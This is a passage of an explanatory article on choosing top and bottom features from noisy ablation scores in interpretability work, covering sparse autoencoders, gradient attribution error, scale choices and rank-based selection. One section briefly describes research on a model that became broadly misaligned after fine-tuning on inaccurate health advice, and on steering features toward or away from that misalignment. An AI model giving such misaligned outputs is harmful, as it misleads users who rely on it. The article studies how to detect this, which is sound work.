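# Ranks or magnitudes: choosing the top and bottom features from noisy ablation scores

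## Ablation scores and the selection of top and bottom features

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. In ablation, one of their basic experiments, they switch off one part of a language model, run the model again on the same text and record how much the output changes. That change is the part's ablation score. Large models have far more parts than anyone could examine, so researchers sort the parts by score and study those that most supported the output and those that most suppressed it. The scores usually come from a limited set of prompts (input texts) and vary from one prompt to the next, so chance partly determines which parts rank at the top and bottom.

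### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer produces an activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A single number in that vector rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. The usual explanation is that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and that these directions overlap slightly, which allows more concepts than the vector has entries.

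A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. In the notation that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, an activation $x$ becomes

$$x = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x)\,v_j + \varepsilon(x).$$

Here $v_j$ is a fixed direction, $f_j(x)$ is the strength of that direction in this activation, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the $f_j$, so nearly all of them are zero on any one token. Each $j$ indexes one latent of the SAE, and a latent is active, or fires, when its $f_j$ is above zero. A feature is any unit whose effect researchers score. In most current work, this is one SAE latent, but the same reasoning applies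 to attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens), connections between parts of the model, and input variables.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature fires on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on bugs in computer code. The SAEs released with *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* cover every layer of the open Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, so researchers outside the large companies can run the same kind of search.

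### How one feature gets its score

Zero-ablation sets $f_j$ to zero, which subtracts $f_j(x)\,v_j$ from the activation, and the rest of the model then runs on the edited vector. Mean-ablation sets $f_j$ to its average over a set of prompts. In both cases, researchers normally leave the error term $\varepsilon(x)$ in place, so that the output changes only because of the feature.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean-ablation slightly more principled than zero-ablation, because an activation of zero has no special meaning inside a model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean-ablation removes the information that varies across the prompts and keeps what is constant. Suppose every prompt asks which language people speak in some country. A feature for "question about languages" is then about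 equally active on all of them, so mean-ablation barely changes it, while zero-ablation removes it entirely. Zero-ablating an inactive SAE latent changes nothing and gives a score of exactly zero, whereas mean-ablating it makes it weakly active.

The choice of replacement value alone can change how components rank. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, scored the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct next word is "John". Their reference scores came from replacing each component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with that reference (1 would mean an identical order) was 0.825 for mean-ablation and 0.590 for zero-ablation. More prompts would not close such a gap, because the methods measure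 different quantities.

Now the formula. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the unedited model gives to the target token on prompt $i$, and $p_i^{(-j)}$ the probability after the ablation of feature $j$. The score on one prompt, and the average over $n$ prompts, are

$$s_{ij} = p_i - p_i^{(-j)}, \qquad \bar{s}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{ij}.$$

A positive score means the feature supported the output, and a negative score means the feature suppressed it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example of a negative score. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zero-ablating one latent raises this probability to 0.403, so the latent's score on that prompt is −0.054.

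Papers differ on the sign of the score. Marks and colleagues subtract the output before ablation from the output after it, as do Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) in *A is for Absorption*, so their most negative features are the top features under the formula above. Many researchers also replace the probability with its logarithm, or with the difference between the logits (the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities) of a right and a wrong answer. These replacements change the noise in the scores but not the arithmetic.

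### Gradient attribution

An exact score takes one run of the model per feature and per prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically use an SAE with 2 million latents, so a full sweep on 100 prompts would take 200 million runs. Ablating individual neurons at each token position can take even more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Zero-ablation takes fewer runs because inactive latents can be skipped, but a 50-token prompt with 300 active latents per token still takes 15,000 runs.

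Gradient attribution avoids the sweep. One backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the derivative of the output with respect to every feature at once. Multiplying each derivative by the distance the ablation would move the feature gives a first-order estimate of the score:

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sum_{t} \left(f_{ijt} - r_j\right)\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial f_{ijt}},$$

where $f_{ijt}$ is the strength of feature $j$ at token $t$ of prompt $i$, and $r_j$ is the replacement value: zero for zero-ablation, the average for mean-ablation. The literature often calls the method attribution patching.

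The gradient estimate approximates a curve with a straight line. In a toy model whose output probability is $1/(1+e^{-2f})$ for a single feature $f$, the probability at $f=1$ is 0.88. Zero-ablation drops it to 0.50, so the exact score is 0.38. The gradient estimate is the slope at $f=1$ times the change in $f$, or 0.21, little more than half the true value, because the curve has already flattened out there. In real models, most of the curvature is elsewhere in the network. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces the main error to the combined nonlinear response of all the later layers, and corrects for it with a second-order term that takes one more backward pass per component. Kramár and colleagues describe another failure, in which a feature's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel and a small error in one of them makes an important feature look negligible.

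The approximation works fairly well for screening. Guo and colleagues compared it with exact single-latent ablations on four pairs of model and SAE, and it predicted the sign of the nonzero effects in 91 to 97% of cases. Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between estimated and exact scores in their case studies. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, eight of the ten features with the highest gradient attribution were also among the ten with the largest exact effect, compared with three of the ten most active features. Templeton and colleagues call this example somewhat cherry-picked. The two mismatches on this single prompt come from error in the approximation, which adds to the variation between prompts and is not reliably removed by averaging over more of them.

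### Score, sort, keep, study

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the prompts and the output to measure.
2. Score every feature, usually by gradient attribution, and average over the prompts.
3. Sort the features by average score and keep the $k$ highest and the $k$ lowest.
4. Study those few: ablate them exactly, read the texts on which they fire, or steer with them, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction while the model writes.

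In the OpenAI work, Dupre la Tour and Mossing took a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions. They scored the latents by the difference in attribution within each pair, kept the top 100, steered with each one and had GPT-5 grade the results. Many of these 100 could push a model toward or away from misalignment. Fewer of the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one could do so.

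With 2 million latents, a list of 100 keeps one in 20,000. The sorting step matters mainly because a feature left out by chance is never examined again, whereas later steps can expose one that was included by chance.

Some researchers select from only one end of the list, while others sort by absolute value and so select from both. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) estimates the effects of 1,600 attention heads from one backward pass, then measures the 40 largest exactly by ablation, whatever their sign. The number selected, $k$, doesn't have to be fixed. Marks and colleagues keep every feature above a threshold, and *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) counts how many features it takes to reach 50, 80 or 90% of the total absolute attribution.

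### What the list is for

Whether a selection rule is good depends on what happens to the list afterwards, and there are three common uses.

One reason to select the top and bottom features is to find candidates for study. Heimersheim and Nanda call this exploratory work, as opposed to confirming an existing hypothesis. The scores matter only for deciding which features go on the list, and a wrong entry wastes the time spent examining it.

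Ablation scores can also be used to estimate effects, such as that removing a certain feature lowers the probability of an answer by five percentage points. This requires a number in the original units, which a ranking doesn't provide, and preferably one measured on prompts that weren't used to select the features. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that statistics on how features vary with a behaviour are useful for finding candidates, but that a claim about what an intervention does needs evidence from that intervention.

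The last use is to build a small set of features, a circuit, that reproduces a behaviour by itself. Marks and colleagues tested circuits by mean-ablating everything outside them. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open model, fewer than 100 nodes (features and SAE error terms) accounted for most of the performance, while a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The sizes of effects matter for this use because a few large effects may explain most of the behaviour. Interactions between features also matter, but scores from ablating one feature at a time miss them.

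The bottom features complicate this last use because a set that leaves them out may perform as well as the full model, or better, without working in the same way. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, therefore has separate measures for how well a circuit performs and how closely it matches the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the second measure for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour.

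### Three tools for judging noise

The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average and the population's average, where the population here is all prompts of the kind under study. For $n$ independently drawn prompts, the estimate is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose a feature scores 0.02, 0.00, 0.05 and 0.01 on four prompts. The average is 0.02, the standard deviation is about 0.022, and the standard error is about 0.011. Another feature with an average of 0.015 could easily be the stronger one.

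The bootstrap reaches a similar answer by repeated resampling, and it also works for quantities that have no simple formula. One draws four scores at random from the original four, with replacement, and averages them. For example, a draw of 0.05, 0.05, 0.00 and 0.01 averages 0.0275, while a draw of 0.00, 0.00, 0.02 and 0.01 averages 0.0075. After a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the averages gives an interval for the true average, though with only four prompts this interval is too narrow. To test a whole list, one resamples the prompts many times, each time recomputing every feature's score and sorting again.

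The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two of the resulting lists. It is the number of features that both lists share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two lists of ten with six features in common contain fourteen different features, so their index is 6/14, or 0.43. This is lower than the share of each list that also appears in the other, which is 60%. When Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, selected attention heads and feed-forward blocks for the same task with two different attribution methods, the average index was 0.23. Two sets of equal size with that index share a little over a third of their members.

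### The question

Magnitude-based and rank-based selection both produce a top-$k$ list by sorting features on a single number, but they differ in how they compute that number from a feature's $n$ scores. Magnitude-based selection uses the average score $\bar{s}_j$, or its absolute value. Rank-based selection uses only the order of the scores, for example by ranking all features within each prompt and averaging each feature's ranks.

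Ranks and magnitudes can favor different features even on very little data. Suppose feature A scores 0.02 on each of four prompts, and feature B scores 0.00 on three of them and 0.12 on the fourth. B has the higher average, 0.03 against 0.02, but A ranks above B on three of the four prompts. If the 0.12 is a fluke, a list with room for only one feature should include A. If B has a strong effect on a quarter of all prompts, leaving it out may be a mistake. The general problem is to decide which statistic of a feature's scores should determine whether it enters the list, given a table of noisy scores $s_{ij}$ for $m$ features on $n$ prompts, where $m$ is often in the millions and $n$ is sometimes below fifty.

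## Why probability changes are noisy

An average ablation score combines a real effect with several errors, and more prompts reduce only some of these errors. Fix the type of ablation and the output measure, and let $\theta_j$ be feature $j$'s average effect over all prompts of the kind under study. The average score from $n$ prompts is then

$$\bar s_j = \theta_j + b_j + e_j, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(e_j) = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n} + \frac{\tau_j^2}{nK}.$$

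Here $b_j$ is a bias, usually caused by gradient attribution, that averaging over more prompts does not remove. The random error $e_j$ depends on $\sigma_j$, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts. The term with $\tau_j$ applies only when researchers estimate probabilities by sampling, with $K$ completions per prompt before the ablation and $K$ after it. A different type of ablation or output measure changes $\theta_j$ itself, so the score measures a different quantity.

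Suppose the bias is 0.01, $\sigma_j$ is 0.05 and there is no sampling. With 25 prompts the standard error is also 0.01. With 400 prompts it falls to 0.0025, but the bias stays at 0.01.

### Differences between prompts

Most ablation studies use teacher forcing, which means they feed the model the prompt together with the target answer and record the probability of each target token. This involves no sampling, so a second run gives the same number, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) reran three sets of attention-head ablations on a CPU, and the saved results matched byte for byte.

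The random error then comes only from the choice of prompts. In Huang's main task, GPT-2 small read four random words and then the first three again, and the target was the fourth word. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts and measured their effects on 100 others. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the target by 0.41 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.47. That interval implies a standard error of about 0.03 and a standard deviation across prompts of about 0.3. With only four prompts, the standard error would be about 0.15. Huang's prompts all have the same form, and the effect would usually vary more across prompts that differ in wording and subject.

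The ablation score removes one large source of variation because it compares two runs on the same prompt. Suppose the probability of the target varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.25, while the effect of the ablation varies with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 25 prompts, the paired score has a standard error of 0.01. If the ablated runs used 25 different prompts instead, the standard error would be 0.07.

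Most SAE latents are inactive on most prompts, which creates a further problem. A latent that fires on one prompt in twenty has a 36% chance of not firing on any of 20 random prompts. If it never fires, zero-ablation gives it a score of exactly zero on every prompt, so its estimated standard error is also zero, although nobody has observed its effect.

### Sampled completions

Some behaviours have no single target token. To measure how often a model gives harmful medical advice, for example, researchers sample completions, have a person or another model grade each one, and report the share judged harmful. With $K$ independent completions and a true probability $p$, this share has a variance of $p(1-p)/K$. The score is the difference between the shares with and without the ablation.

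Take a single prompt with $p = 0.3$ and 50 completions per arm. If the ablation changes $p$ only slightly, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} \approx 0.09.$$

A true change of 0.05 is about half of that, and a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect it only about 8% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, each arm needs

$$K \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}300$$

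completions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Testing 300 latents this way would take about 390,000 ablated completions.

All 300 latents can share the same unablated completions. If these happen to include too many harmful answers, every score is too high by the same amount. This doesn't affect the order of the features, but it can give a feature with a small effect the wrong sign.

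The standard error depends on how the completions are divided among prompts. Suppose the effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.08, and there are 1,000 completions per arm. With 100 completions on each of 10 prompts, the standard error is about 0.033. With 10 completions on each of 100 prompts, it is about 0.022. Treating all 1,000 completions as independent gives 0.020 in both cases, which is much too small for the 10-prompt design.

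Evaluations of whole models often treat related samples as independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites a finding that standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the naive ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. That paper's own method resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. In ablation studies, prompts that fill one template with different names or countries are not independent either.

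Grading can also add bias. If a grader mislabels 10% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones, a true difference of 0.05 will appear as 0.04 on average, and sampling more completions won't correct this error.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using next-token probabilities where possible, which avoids the sampling error. A researcher could turn the behaviour into a yes-or-no question and measure the probability of "Yes". But a feature that affects this answer may not affect what the model writes freely, so the more precise measurement is useful only if features' effects on the answer correlate with their effects on free writing.

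### Errors in the gradient estimate

Gradient attribution has no sampling error on a given prompt, but its approximation error can be large. Zhang and Wang compared it with exact interventions that replaced a component's activation with the one from a contrasting prompt. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of true effects, depending on the model and task. On the task of choosing the right name, gradient attribution underestimated the effect of one attention head in GPT-2 small by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 7th by its exact effect but 27th by gradient attribution, so a top-20 list based on gradient attribution would have left it out.

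Averaging over prompts often doesn't solve this, because a component's errors often have the same sign across prompts and so don't cancel. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) showed this in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and a component's error on one set of prompts closely predicted its error on another. They then measured some attention heads exactly on a few prompts and added each head's average error to its gradient estimate on new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averaged estimates by 75 to 79% in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so most of the error that remained after averaging was a stable bias of particular heads.

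This correction can increase the error. For Qwen2.5-7B on the name task, it did so by 52%, and Zhang and colleagues did not establish that it helped identify the ten heads with the largest average effects. Selection depends on how the bias differs between features. If every estimate were 0.01 too high, the order from top to bottom would stay the same, although an order by absolute value could change. A bias confined to a few features can move them onto or off the list.

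### The choice of ablation

Zero-ablation and mean-ablation can point to different components even with plenty of data. In one test on Gemma-2-2B, a researcher looked for the attention head that drives an SAE latent that fires when a word or phrase repeats. The researcher ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences with a repeated token, and measured the change in the latent's activation, not in an output probability.

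| Head ablated | Change under zero-ablation | Change under mean-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Under zero-ablation, head 3 looks like the main driver of the latent. Under mean-ablation, head 2 has the largest effect, in the opposite direction, and none of these heads supports the latent. The test covers only one model and one layer, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

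The two methods differ because only zero-ablation removes a component's average output, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) also notes. For SAE latents, the gradient formula gives the difference between the two scores. Let $f_i$ be the latent's activation at one token of prompt $i$ and $g_i$ the derivative of the target probability with respect to it. To first order, the average scores are

$$\bar s^{\,\text{zero}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i\, g_i = \bar f\,\bar g + \operatorname{cov}(f,g), \qquad \bar s^{\,\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)\,g_i = \operatorname{cov}(f,g).$$

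A latent gets a high score under mean-ablation only if it is more active on the prompts where it helps more. Mean-ablation and zero-ablation give similar scores when the average activation is close to zero, as it is for latents that fire rarely.

Measurements on other components fit this account. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in grammatical accuracy from zero-ablation and mean-ablation. The correlation between them was 0.988 or higher in five models with average activations near zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero. The choice of ablation can also make little difference when a group of important heads is removed. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B most important for school mathematics reduced performance by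 41% under zero-ablation and 36% under mean-ablation, a difference within the variation between data samples.

Neither zero-ablation nor mean-ablation isolates the loss of information. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, which removes a component's information about the prompt, from spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later layers false information. They reduced spoofing by searching for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. For the median component of GPT-2 small, this "optimal ablation" did 11% as much damage as zero-ablation and 33% as much as mean-ablation. Much of an ordinary ablation score may therefore come from the replacement value.

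Ablation can also understate how much a component normally contributes, because other components may compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% correctly measures the effect of removing the component but underestimates its normal contribution.

A programming error can look like noise too. Huang audited existing code that zeroed part of an attention layer's output after the model had mixed the heads. The resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with those from correct single-head ablations, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. Running the faulty code on more prompts would have made the scores more precise, but they would still have measured the effect of the wrong intervention.

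### Features that switch on and off

In some SAEs, an ablation can make latent activations jump suddenly. A TopK SAE computes a raw score for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. (This $k$ is a setting of the SAE, not the length of the researcher's list.) If a latent is just below the cutoff, a tiny increase in its raw score can raise its activation from zero to about the cutoff value.

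Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs from neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. These SAEs keep 16 or 32 of 32,768 latents at each token. Zeroing one active latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. The latents that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84% of the total squared change in activations, and the activation of a typical one moved 6 to 10 times as far as its raw score. Reducing a latent by a tenth instead of zeroing it changed the active set in only 19 to 25% of cases.

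For comparison, Li tested a pair of ReLU SAEs, which keep every latent with a positive raw score. Ablations often switched latents on or off in these SAEs too, in 69% of cases, but these latents accounted for only 5% of the squared change because their activations grow gradually from zero.

These jumps may not reach the model's output. A TopK SAE describes the next layer's activation, and when its set of active latents changes, its reconstruction error also changes and largely cancels the jump. On a subject–verb agreement task, Li predicted the activations of the next layer's latents after an ablation and inserted them into the model, leaving the old reconstruction error in place. Predictions that allowed for latents switching on or off were much more accurate for the latents themselves, but their average error on the model's preference between verb forms was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146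 for predictions that ignored switching and 0.237 for assuming no change.

TopK switching in later SAEs does not affect the basic ablation score, which is computed by editing one layer and letting the model run on from there. It matters when researchers score effects on a later layer's latents, or insert SAEs at several layers and hold their error terms fixed. Switching causes jumps that are repeatable on a given prompt, but small differences between prompts determine which latents cross the cutoff. Averaging over prompts reduces this variation, but it does not remove the error in a gradient estimate that assumes the same latents stay active.

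### Probability and log-odds

Part of the variation between prompts comes from measuring effects as changes in probability. Let $z$ be the logit of the target token, and let $R$ be the sum of $e^{\text{logit}}$ over all other tokens. The probability of the target and its log-odds are

$$p = \frac{e^z}{e^z+R}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = z - \log R.$$

If a feature adds 2 to the target's logit and leaves the others alone, the log-odds rise by exactly 2 on every prompt. The change in probability depends on the starting point. Since $dp/d\ell = p(1-p)$, a small shift $\Delta\ell$ gives

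$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta\ell.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so the same small shift changes the probability about 25 times as much at $p = 0.5$. Larger shifts require the exact formula. A shift of 2 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but raises a probability of 0.002 only to 0.015. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with increases of 40 percentage points and 1 percentage point, depending on the starting probability.

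A feature with a consistent effect on log-odds can look noisy when its effect is measured in probability. Suppose ablating a feature lowers the log-odds by 0.5 on each of four prompts, which start at probabilities of 0.05, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99. The probability falls by 0.019, 0.122, 0.055 and 0.006. The average drop is 0.051, with a standard error of 0.026.

At a starting probability of 0.99, the probability curve is even flatter than in the earlier toy model of gradient attribution. If an ablation lowers the probability to 0.50 and the log-odds fall linearly, the gradient estimate is 0.05, about a tenth of the true score of 0.49. A gradient of the log-odds would be exact here.

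The choice of scale can reverse the order of two features. In the following example, ablating X affects only the first of two prompts, and ablating Y affects only the second. The last three columns give the average fall over both prompts.

| Feature | Effect of ablation | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | first prompt, 0.50 to 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Y | second prompt, 0.99 to 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

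X has the larger effect on probability, but Y's effect on log-odds is five times X's. Both rankings are correct. Probability is the better scale for measuring how often the model will produce the target token, while log-odds show how strongly a feature pushes the model toward that token, even on prompts where other features almost determine the answer.

Log-probability is a common compromise. Its derivative with respect to the log-odds is $1-p$, so it stays sensitive when $p$ is near 0 but loses sensitivity when $p$ is near 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a rise from 99% to 99.9999%, which adds only 0.01 to the log-probability. The same rise adds 9.2 to the log-odds.

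Another option is the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that this equals the log-odds between the two answers. Features that raise both logits equally, such as one that makes any name more likely, don't change it. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree, but they advise checking each answer separately, because the difference can also rise when the wrong answer becomes less likely.

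### Floors and ceilings

Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so an ablation score on a prompt with starting probability $p$ must lie between $-(1-p)$ and $p$. At $p = 0.95$, a feature that supports the answer can score up to 0.95, but one that suppresses it can score no lower than −0.05. Researchers often choose prompts that the model answers correctly and confidently, which limits how negative the bottom features' scores can be. At $p = 0.03$, the top features are limited instead, to scores of at most 0.03.

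Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found an attention head that this limit hid. Earlier work had identified two heads in GPT-2 small that push the model away from the right name. Zhang and Nanda ran the model on altered sentences, restored the original activation of one head at a time, and measured the change in the probability of the original answer. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean across heads, which for a harmful head meant an effect below −0.027. But the original answer started with an average probability of only 0.03, so no effect could be lower than −0.03. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and was missed, although measuring the logit difference detected both. With a different alteration that left the starting probability at 0.13, measuring probability also detected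 both heads.

Changing the measure can also change where a computation appears to happen. Zhang and Nanda restored activations at different tokens of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. The effects at the last token of the prompt's subject were 4.3 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.2 times when measured by logit difference.

Accuracy is even more limited, since it changes only when the model's first choice changes. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts right, although its average log-probability of −0.83 corresponds to a typical probability of only 0.44. An ablation could lower that probability a lot without changing any answers. On an arithmetic task, the model's accuracy was 0%, so no ablation could reduce it, but log-probability could still fall.

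Log-odds have no floor or ceiling, but they magnify sampling error when the probability is near 0 or 1. For a share estimated from $K$ completions, the standard error of the log-odds is approximately $1/\sqrt{K\,p(1-p)}$. With 50 completions, this is 0.31 at $p = 0.3$ and 1.0 at $p = 0.02$. If none of the 50 completions shows the behaviour, the estimated log-odds are minus infinity, and one such prompt makes the average meaningless. Log-odds therefore work much better for teacher-forced probabilities, which are exact on each prompt, than for shares estimated from a few dozen graded completions.

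## Where ranks can enter, and when they are more robust

If we sort features by their average score and keep the top $k$, we get the same list whether we describe the cutoff as a rank or a magnitude. A cut at rank 100, for example, keeps exactly the features above some average score, so calling the method a ranking doesn't make it more robust. Using ranks can change the list only if we replace the individual scores $s_{ij}$ with ranks before averaging over the prompts.

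### Ranks across features, prompts and tokens

One can rank all features against each other within a prompt. Let $r_{ij}$ be the position of feature $j$ on prompt $i$, with 1 for the highest score. The average rank over $n$ prompts is

$$\bar r_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{ij}.$$

The top features are those with the lowest average rank, and the bottom features are those with the highest.

One can also rank a single feature's scores across prompts to test whether it has an effect. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the feature's $n$ scores by absolute size, from smallest to largest, and adds up the ranks of the positive scores. If the scores are only noise, symmetric around zero, this sum should be about half the sum of all the ranks. The Mann–Whitney test compares the feature's scores on two groups of prompts, such as prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that don't. Its statistic,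 divided by the number of pairs, is the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a random prompt from one group scores higher than a random prompt from the other.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied this comparison to activations. They recorded the maximum activation of each of 16,384 latents in 1,000 passages of step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 other passages. The 100 latents with the highest ROC-AUC overlapped substantially with the 100 that had the largest standardised difference in means, a magnitude measure. Latents on either list had to pass the same three thresholds, which made overlap more likely. Of the latents selected by ROC-AUC, 95 became more active when the researchers inserted a few typical tokens into text without reasoning, and none met their criteria for a feature that tracks reasoning itself.

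Ranking activations instead of using their magnitudes also did little to find features with large ablation effects. Selecting features by their estimated effects helped far more. Guo and colleagues selected sets of up to ten latents in 28 combinations of model and task, then zero-ablated each set on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by the correlation between activation and the answer's log-probability changed that log-probability by about 0.12 standard deviations on average, compared with about 0.14 for sets chosen by a rank-based Mann–Whitney test on the same activations and about 1.07 for sets chosen by gradient attribution. Attribution had an advantage because it maximised an estimate of the effect that the ablations measured.

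A third kind of rank is the position of a token in the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use it in their output score, which estimates whether a feature will be useful for steering. They multiply the feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens it promotes most. They then amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take whichever of those tokens now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the score is the increase in

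$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

This is almost entirely a magnitude score, despite the rank in its formula. If a token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, $r$ tokens, including itself, have a probability of at least $p$, so $rp$ cannot exceed 1. The rank term therefore lowers $P$ by at most $1/|V|$, or about 0.000004 for Gemma 2's 256,000-token vocabulary. This is well below 0.0001, the lowest threshold that Arad and colleagues tested.

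The score did help with steering. On a benchmark for Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement, but they compare against the lower scores that the benchmark's creators had published.

### Four features on five prompts

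The following table shows how far the target token's probability falls, in percentage points, when each of four features is ablated.

| Feature | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Mean | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 8.4 | 3.0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

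The order is B, A, C, D by mean score, but A, C, B, D by mean rank. B ranks fourth, third, fourth and third on prompts 1 to 4, and its first place on prompt 5 isn't enough to lift its mean rank above A's or C's. A top-two list would therefore contain B and A if chosen by mean score, but A and C if chosen by mean rank.

The 40 could be a glitch. The gradient estimate may be far off on that prompt, a few sampled completions may be unusual, or the prompt may contain an error. If so, the ranks give the better order, because B's average without prompt 5 is 0.5 points, which puts it near the bottom of this group.

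But B could also be a rare feature with the largest real effect of the four. It might respond to a topic that only prompt 5 mentions, so we wouldn't expect it to affect the other prompts. In that case, using ranks lowers B's position even though B matters most whenever that topic comes up.

Even if the 40 is real, B's place depends on how common such prompts are. If a share $q$ of all prompts resembles prompt 5, and B's effect is 40 points on those and 0.5 on the rest, its average effect is $0.5 + 39.5q$, which exceeds A's 4.8 when $q$ is above about 11%. Seeing one such prompt out of five leaves $q$ very uncertain, with an exact 95% interval from 0.5% to 72%.

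Repeating the measurement helps only with some of these possibilities. New completions would show whether the score was a sampling accident, and one exact ablation would show whether the gradient estimate was wrong. If the score already came from an exact teacher-forced ablation, repeating it will give 40 again, so the next step is to test B on new prompts that resemble prompt 5.

### Averages over mixed prompts

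B's average of 8.4 doesn't describe any of its five scores. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes the same problem in real models. On average over the whole dataset, an SAE feature seemed important for choosing the right name. But its activations showed that it was involved only in sentences where the repeated name comes first, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and not in those that begin "When John and Mary".

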